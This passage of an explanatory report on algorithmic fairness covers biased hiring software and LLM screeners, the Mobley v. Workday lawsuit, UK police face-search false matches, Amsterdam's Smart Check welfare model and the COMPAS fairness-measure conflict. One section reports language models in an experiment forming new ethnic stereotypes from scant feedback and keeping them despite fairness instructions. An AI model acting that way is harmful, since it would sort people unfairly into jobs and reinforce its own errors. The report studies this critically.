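The researchers also asked whether people could have avoided being rejected everywhere by applying to other jobs. Because the software always gives the same output for the same input, pymetrics could run the stored gameplay of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs they had never sought. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them, about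 145 models on average. With this limit, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A recommendation only gets an application to a recruiter.

### Language models as recruiters

The pymetrics data end in 2022, and employers have since begun to use language models to read CVs. Researchers can test these models by changing a candidate's name or stated group while keeping everything else the same. Such experiments can identify a cause, which the pymetrics study could not, but the researchers invent the applicants and write the instructions.

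*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured White candidates over Black ones by 2.12 percentage points and men over women by 1.92 points. By 2024, OpenAI's models favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and by 2026 the racial gap had disappeared. The newer models from all companies favoured women or neither sex.

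Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people for promotions, loans, university places and the like. Most models chose women slightly more often, and differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent. For layoffs and evictions, the models chose men and women about equally often. In favourable decisions, most models also tended to choose whichever candidate was listed first, a fault that a check by race and sex would miss.

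Results also change with the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Advertisements that stressed assertiveness and independence lowered women's scores, and phrases that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered non-White candidates' scores by more. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, which many real applications don't contain. Rozado likewise found that removing the explicit gender field shrank the preference for women, although the names still partly indicated gender.

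These experiments do not show that language models in general favour one group. An employer would have to test its own model with its own instructions and job advertisements, and repeat the test when the vendor updates the model. Switching vendors may not be enough to avoid a monoculture. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares models from ten providers and reports that their biases are correlated, so that some groups face rejection across the market more often than others.

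Language models can also form a bias during use. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago in which 15 models hired people from four invented ethnic groups and learned after each choice whether the hire had succeeded. The Chinese commentator 快刀青衣 (2026) reports in *AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* that each game had 40 rounds and 20 kinds of job, and that every candidate had a 90% chance of success in any job. The models still sorted the groups into different occupations, and the article reports that they averaged 1.39 on an index of separation, compared with 0.84 for people who played the same game.

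In one example, a model hired a member of the Aima group as a teacher, and the hire failed. It then hired an Aima to collect rubbish, which succeeded, and inferred from these two results what the Aima were good at. With a 10% failure rate for everyone, one failure is almost no evidence about a group, but a model that stops hiring Aima teachers never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. The effect was greater in larger models with stronger reasoning, and telling them to be fair did not remove it. As Exame's *Estudo aponta que a IA tende a desenvolver novos estereótipos* (2026) notes, the experiment did not examine real hiring. Real employers also rarely get such quick and clear feedback. The risk is greatest for a system that keeps learning from the results of its own choices.

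### Mobley v. Workday

US courts have not yet decided whether a vendor is liable when its screening software disadvantages a protected group. The leading case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Employers using it had rejected him more than 100 times. According to Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*, one rejection arrived in the middle of a weekend night, which convinced him that no person had read his application. The timing is weak evidence of this, since a system can send a recruiter's decision at any hour.

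In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The remaining claims rest on disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule, which doesn't require proof of intent. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies away from that theory, but private plaintiffs can still use it. In June 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's further objections, including one to the claim that its software relies on proxies such as employment gaps, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether the surviving claims are true.

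Workday denies discriminating and told ITPro that its software considers applicants' qualifications and ignores their race, age and disabilities. The pymetrics results show why that assurance doesn't rule out discrimination, though they are not evidence about Workday's products, which work differently.

The dispute is now over whether applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class that could include millions of people. They argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide the question of bias once for everyone, as lawyers explain on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. It also asked Lin to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim since she provisionally approved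 it in May 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the features ever scored them. Workday adds that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that holds up, it would weaken the plaintiffs' case considerably, but similar stories from applicants are a poor substitute for comparing selection rates. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age at all because the records obtained for the case do not contain it. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027.

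## Police face searches with unequal false matches

Nobody can say how rejected job applicants would have performed, but a tester who knows who is in each photograph can count exactly how often a face search picks out the wrong person. In December 2025 the UK government published such a test of the software that British police use to search the Police National Database (PND). The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, the pictures officers take of people they detain. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results, police run about 25,000 searches a month, typically with a still from a security camera, a phone or social media. (The Home Office is the UK's interior ministry.)

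### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A neural network first turns the police image, called the probe, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give similar vectors and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The software has already done the same for every picture in the gallery, the collection it searches, so it only has to compare vectors. A common measure of the similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

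$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Vendors use scales of their own, so a score of 0.8 from one product can't be compared with 0.8 from another. The software then returns the gallery pictures that score above a threshold, $T$, with the best match first.

If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test that the Home Office published, therefore measures the false positive identification rate (FPIR):

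$$\text{FPIR}(T) = \frac{\text{searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone above } T}{\text{all searches for people outside the gallery}}$$

Its counterpart, the true positive identification rate, is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that return the right person.

Suppose a burglar's custody photograph scores 0.83 against a blurred still, and a stranger's scores 0.81. A threshold of 0.85 returns neither man, 0.82 returns only the burglar, and 0.80 returns both. Police can't pick the ideal threshold in advance because it differs between images. Sometimes the stranger scores higher, and then no threshold returns only the burglar. Lowering the threshold can only add candidates, so it finds more suspects and more innocent people.

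### Results at five thresholds

The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. It photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the set and 3,914 without it.

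| Threshold | Right person found | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

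Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 produces less than one more correct match per 100 searches for people in the gallery, but 30 more false matches per 100 searches for people who are not in it.

At 0.80, the rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for White people, but that ratio is uncertain. The White rate of 0.04% has a standard error just as large, as would happen if all the false matches came from one volunteer, and one more such volunteer would roughly halve the ratio. Still, the laboratory found less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a gap this large would arise by luck. At lower thresholds the ratio shrinks to about 4 while the gap grows from 5 to 39 percentage points, so reporting only the ratio would make the setting with the largest gap look the fairest.

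The figure for Black people also combines very different rates for men and women. The FPIR differed by age as well, and at 0.80 it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

At a threshold of 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found people at unequal rates: 97.9% of the Asian volunteers in the gallery, 91.3% of the White volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. A missed match loses the police a lead but does not put an innocent person under suspicion.

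The laboratory did not investigate the cause. The developer may have trained the network on too few faces from some groups, so it learned fewer of the features that distinguish their members. The vectors for those members' faces would then lie closer together, and a single threshold would produce more false matches among them.

### Who appears on the list

A false match harms someone whose photo is in the gallery, not the unknown person in the probe image. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so who is at risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this effect by adjusting its results at a threshold of 0.70 to match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales.

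White men made up 69% of those arrests but would be 29% of the top-ranked false candidates. Asian men made up 7% of arrests but would be 27% of the false candidates, and Black women made up 1% of arrests but would be 9% of the false candidates. If each group were searched equally often, Black women would be 37% of the false candidates. The drop from 37% to 9% supports the laboratory's remark that the choice of probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The calculation assumes that the gallery has equal numbers from each group, which is unlikely in the real database.

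### A safer threshold that lasted weeks

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jones (2026) said that the Home Office had the draft findings in March 2024 and that its ministers knew of the bias by October. Police chiefs learned of it in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the announcement to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

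According to the council's documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias and cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, the number returning a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the council, defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz. She said the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

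Whether the reversal protected the public depends on how many of the lost results were correct. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 percentage points of correct matches. Most of the results the police lost may have been false, since the forces counted every lead, whether it pointed to the culprit or to an innocent person. Or real police images may score so much lower than the laboratory's photographs that a strict threshold also excludes the right people. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, and the laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold for images of different quality.

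The size of the database complicates the comparison further. If each comparison with a stranger has a small chance $p$ of passing the threshold, a search of $N$ pictures returns at least one stranger with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

An FPIR of 2.7% with 180,000 pictures implies that $p$ is about 1 in 6.6 million. With 19 million pictures, the same $p$ would return a stranger in 94% of searches for people who are not in the database. That figure can't be right for police searches at the original setting, since only 56% of them returned anyone at all. Comparisons are not independent, and poor images may lower strangers' scores too. Still, the calculation shows why nobody should read the laboratory's percentages as error rates for the live database.

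The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. The Home Office says that when a person is in the gallery, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at that threshold. If that figure comes from the published results, the threshold is about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. That would be hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

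### The replacement and the regulators

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia for a planned national face-matching service. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it "has no statistically significant bias", but the department's own summary claims only that police can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. The old algorithm also had such settings. At 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in FPIR too small to be statistically significant, and at 0.90 there were no false matches to compare. Forces will still have to use a strict threshold, though a better algorithm should make it easier to accept by losing fewer correct matches.

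The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only about a week before the results came out. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity. The ICO has also audited five police forces' use of facial recognition, starting before the results came out. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for searches of stored images, partly because it had no policy for using the Police National Database (PND).

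In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its own inspection, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. It calls face searches a valuable tool when police use them appropriately, but says that forces must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Inspectors also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, exposing the people in them to false matches. The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, and Biometric Update reports that one gives the Home Office until December 2027 to set up the national system. In late 2025 the department had expected the new algorithm to be in operation during 2026.

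### From a false match to an arrest

A false match does no harm if somebody discards it. In Britain, a trained operator compares the faces, and then an investigating officer reviews the match and is supposed to look for other evidence. The Home Office relies heavily on these checks, but the laboratory tested only the software, so its report does not show how many false matches the reviewers catch.

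The inspection offers some evidence of automation bias. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Less experienced investigators often did not realise that a match is only a lead. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identity, but Biometric Update reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, though only 13% of eligible users answered, so the percentage may be off. Neither source measures how often reviewers accept a false match.

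Police may also try to confirm a match by showing a witness a photo line-up, but this is a much weaker check than it seems. The software searches a huge gallery for the faces most like the culprit's, so any innocent man it finds will be a lookalike. Police then ask the witness to pick the face that looks most like the culprit.

A witness's identification is much weaker evidence when the suspect was chosen for resembling the culprit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police suspected him for reasons unrelated to his face. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/10, or 6. If the innocent suspect is there because he resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The operator and the investigating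 officer have the same problem, because they too are comparing faces the software selected for similarity. Phone records, receipts or fingerprints are better checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

Detroit police made this mistake with Robert Williams, whom they arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a still from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then put his picture in a line-up for a security contractor, who had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video. She picked him, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that directly follows one. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests after face searches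 in the United States by June 2026. The true number may be higher, because a suspect may never find out that a face search led police to them.

Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, no police force in Britain had reported a wrongful arrest resulting from a PND face search. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against police surveillance, lists two wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. In one, police held Alvi Choudhury for nine hours. In the other, a roofer from Harlesden in London was taken to court.

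The lack of confirmed PND cases is only mildly reassuring, because few forces have kept the records needed to find them. Forces must audit 1% of their searches, but LBC reports that 22 sent in an incomplete audit return or none at all, and seven had not appointed an auditor. The association of police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the absence of known harm to individuals was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025).

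### One count of errors, two denominators

Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In a trial in Western Australia, a system scanned 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts. Eight were wrong, which is 0.0009% of the scans and 3.8% of the alerts. The first percentage is the chance that the system wrongly flags a passer-by. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs the second, which is the chance that an alert is wrong.

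Police announcements tend to report false alerts as a share of faces scanned. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* quotes London's Metropolitan Police as reporting "just one false alert" from almost half a million scans in Croydon, and notes that the force had not released its full evaluation. One false alert would be 0.5% of all alerts if the cameras raised 200, and 10% if they raised 10. Even a rare error can matter to the person misidentified. The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, who says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

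For searches of stored photographs, how often a match is right also depends on how many of the suspects are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and 500 of the women are in the database. At the laboratory's rates, the software finds 497 of them and returns strangers in about 50 of the other 500 searches, so 91% of its matches are right. If only 50 of the women are in the database, it finds all or nearly all of them but returns strangers in 94 of the other 950 searches, so only 35% of its matches are right. For White people the figure would still be 99%, though the similarity score would look the same to the officer in every case.

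### What the searches achieve

The main argument for the tool is speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone took around 14 days without a face search and typically minutes with one. It also describes the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police ran a search using images from the bus and other cameras and arrested him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life in 2021. Face searches can also identify missing or dead people. HMICFRS adds that they have reduced the need to circulate suspects' pictures in the media, which shows their faces to far more strangers than a database search does.

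Gikay (2026), an academic who opposes a ban, cites more than 900 arrests of wanted people in one year through the Metropolitan Police's live cameras. He argues that bans would also prevent police from gathering the evidence needed for good regulation. This is a reasonable argument for closely monitored use, but it is weaker where forces do not keep the evidence. The arrest total doesn't show how many of those people police would have caught anyway, and Biometric Update reports that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from searching stored images.

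Large gaps between groups are also not inevitable. NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms in 2019 and found that many falsely matched some groups 10 to 100 times as often as others, but the algorithms with the smallest differences in searches of large galleries were also among the most accurate. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had already made the problem widely known by testing three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Those programs did not search for individuals and are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about police software today.

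More recently, the National Physical Laboratory tested a live facial recognition algorithm from Corsight. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds tested. The PND uses a 2020 version of Cognitec's software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec had updated the software several times before the Home Office published the test of it, and NIST had recorded improvements, but the police were still using the old version.

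## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the conflict between fairness measures

In November 2023, Amsterdam's welfare department stopped a trial of Smart Check, an algorithm that chose which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. The department stopped the trial because it could not show that the algorithm treated groups equally. The city gave unusual access to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who published their findings in June 2025.

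European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly, although Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the differences as too small to change the findings.

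### What the city built

Dutch officials had reason to be careful with fraud algorithms. The national government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes how a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam put people with limited Dutch at a disadvantage.

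Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

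The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes.

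The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, and any bias in the caseworkers' judgements would pass to the model. The sample also differed from the people the model would later score. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries.

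The city consulted its data protection officer, outside experts and the consulting firm Deloitte. It also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and the developers removed that variable and others. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate, but the city went ahead.

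### Reweighting the training data

Before the trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people the model wrongly flags in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

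The first model failed the test. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, a rare step, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

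The developers tried to fix the nationality gap by reweighting the training data, which makes some examples count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy. A model trained on these data will associate characteristics common among the non-Western applicants with being investigation-worthy. Reweighting counts each of the 60 investigation-worthy non-Western applicants as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, so both sets total 50. For Western applicants, the 40 investigation-worthy cases get the larger weight and the other 60 get the smaller one. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

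This worked on the city's old data. Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse found that the new weights widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

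### The live trial

The trial took place between spring and late summer 2023 (accounts disagree about the exact months). The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time the city's investigators acted on its flags. According to Lighthouse, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, reversing the earlier gaps. It also flagged more people than the old process did, and its flags were about as likely to be justified.

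Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, saying the city's final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives, with an inconclusive result on bias. The journalists' account is better documented, since they published their methods and the underlying totals, but their comparison of the model with caseworkers is uncertain. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed the same applications in parallel, whereas Lighthouse says the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse is right, the comparison relies on the caseworkers' earlier record with different applicants.

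The developers had trained the model on data full of problem cases, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which explains part of the poor performance. Lighthouse found the reversal of the gaps harder to explain.

Reweighting balances groups on average in one sample, and that balance may depend on errors that happen to cancel out. For example, a model might wrongly flag people for having many past addresses or for having unusual assets.

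| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | Non-Western | Western |
|---|---|---|
| Old sample: addresses | 10 | 5 |
| Old sample: assets | 5 | 10 |
| **Old sample: total** | **15** | **15** |
| New sample: addresses | 5 | 2.5 |
| New sample: assets | 5 | 10 |
| **New sample: total** | **10** | **12.5** |

In the new sample, half as many people in each group have many past addresses. The model treats every kind of applicant as before, but it now wrongly flags Western applicants 25% more often. Any distribution shift that affects the two sources of error differently can have this effect. The shift was large in Amsterdam, where the model went from a selected set of past investigations to all incoming applications in the trial.

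Chance could also have produced some of the reversal. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (80) and 12.2% of the women (about 98), a relative gap of 22%. The test statistic used earlier for hiring gaps would be 1.4, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. The same 22% gap would be much harder to attribute to luck if the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, because the statistic would then be 2.1.

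The city and the journalists also compared several groups, including three age cut-offs and two kinds of parenthood, which made it more likely that at least one gap would appear by chance. The apparent success of the reweighting could also be due to chance.

At the lower error rates, a trial would need about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between men and women. Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted perhaps 12 more months of testing. At the same pace, that would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications, which might have shown whether the gap was real. But more people would have faced investigation during the extra testing.

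### The dispute over COMPAS

Even a huge trial would not have settled which measure of fairness Amsterdam should use. That problem became widely known through COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Some US courts consult it when they decide on bail or sentencing. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica journalists compared the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Both sides of the argument about whether COMPAS was fair used this data.

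| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. As the last row shows, about 60% of defendants with a medium or high score reoffended in each group.

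Both descriptions of the data are correct, and each matches a reasonable idea of fairness. A defendant who will not reoffend wants the same protection from a false alarm as anyone else, and a judge wants a given score to mean the same thing for every defendant.

### Why the measures conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group who really do reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the model catches $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

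$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Take two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
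| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Suppose the false positive rate had to be 30% in both groups, with the false negative rate kept at 30%. The model would then wrongly flag 240 people in the second group instead of 60. Only 37% of its flags there would be correct, compared with 70% in the first group, so a flag would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

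Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores, without any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for a calibrated score, so that of the people who score 0.6, for example, 60% reoffend in each group. They also wanted people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, $x$, and people who do not to have the same average score, $y$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

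$$px + (1-p)y = p \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p = \frac{y}{1-x+y}$$

Since $x$ and $y$ are the same for both groups, $p$ must be the same too, unless $x=1$ and $y=0$. In that case the fraction is undefined and the score predicts everyone's outcome perfectly. The two exceptions are therefore equal base rates and perfect prediction, and neither is common where officials feel they need a risk score.

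### The same conflict in Amsterdam

Lighthouse published these results for Amsterdam's first model, before the reweighting:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

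The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group who did not need investigation, and hence base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. In Chouldechova's equation, those base rates alone would make the non-Dutch false positive rate 1.67 times the Dutch one. The actual ratio was 1.70. (The differences in the other two factors nearly cancelled out.)

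This does not show that the model was fair, because the base rates came from city staff's judgements. If staff more readily called a non-Dutch applicant's mistakes serious, the 60% figure would be too high, and the error would carry through the equation. COMPAS has a similar weakness, since records of reoffending partly reflect policing.

The city's chosen measure also does not guarantee equal protection for people who have done nothing wrong. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, then with base rates of 47% and 60%, it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. The non-Dutch rate is higher because a smaller share of that group did not need investigation, so the same number of wrong flags per 100 applicants is spread over fewer people.

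Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in how often flags were wrong. Lighthouse compares this to whack-a-mole and calls it mathematically guaranteed, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. They rule out closing every gap at once, but an inaccurate model may have plenty of room to narrow several together. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, improving the PPV to 0.9 and the FNR to 0.1 would cut the false positive rates from 30% and 7.5% to 10% and 2.5%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, and the gap would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5.

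The theorems are a poor reason to do nothing, because officials can still decide which error does the most damage and make it less harmful. For instance, they could follow up a flag with a request for a missing document instead of a home visit. The theorems also apply to human decisions. Chouldechova's equation uses only counts of people, so caseworkers who screen groups with different base rates face the same conflict, even if no one measures it.

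### Whether to abandon such models or keep testing them

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the trial in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. He later said that he could hardly have defended an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning said more cautiously that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, a description that fits a trial of this size better. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

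Some of those involved concluded that cities should not use such models at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had recommended stopping before the alderman did. He argued that Smart Check risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify the risk. He also warned that correcting bias on one characteristic could leave bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. Testing every combination would be difficult because each group contains fewer people. Amnesty International warned in *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) of a high risk of discrimination wherever governments use algorithms to look for possible rule-breaking. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that the city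 would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

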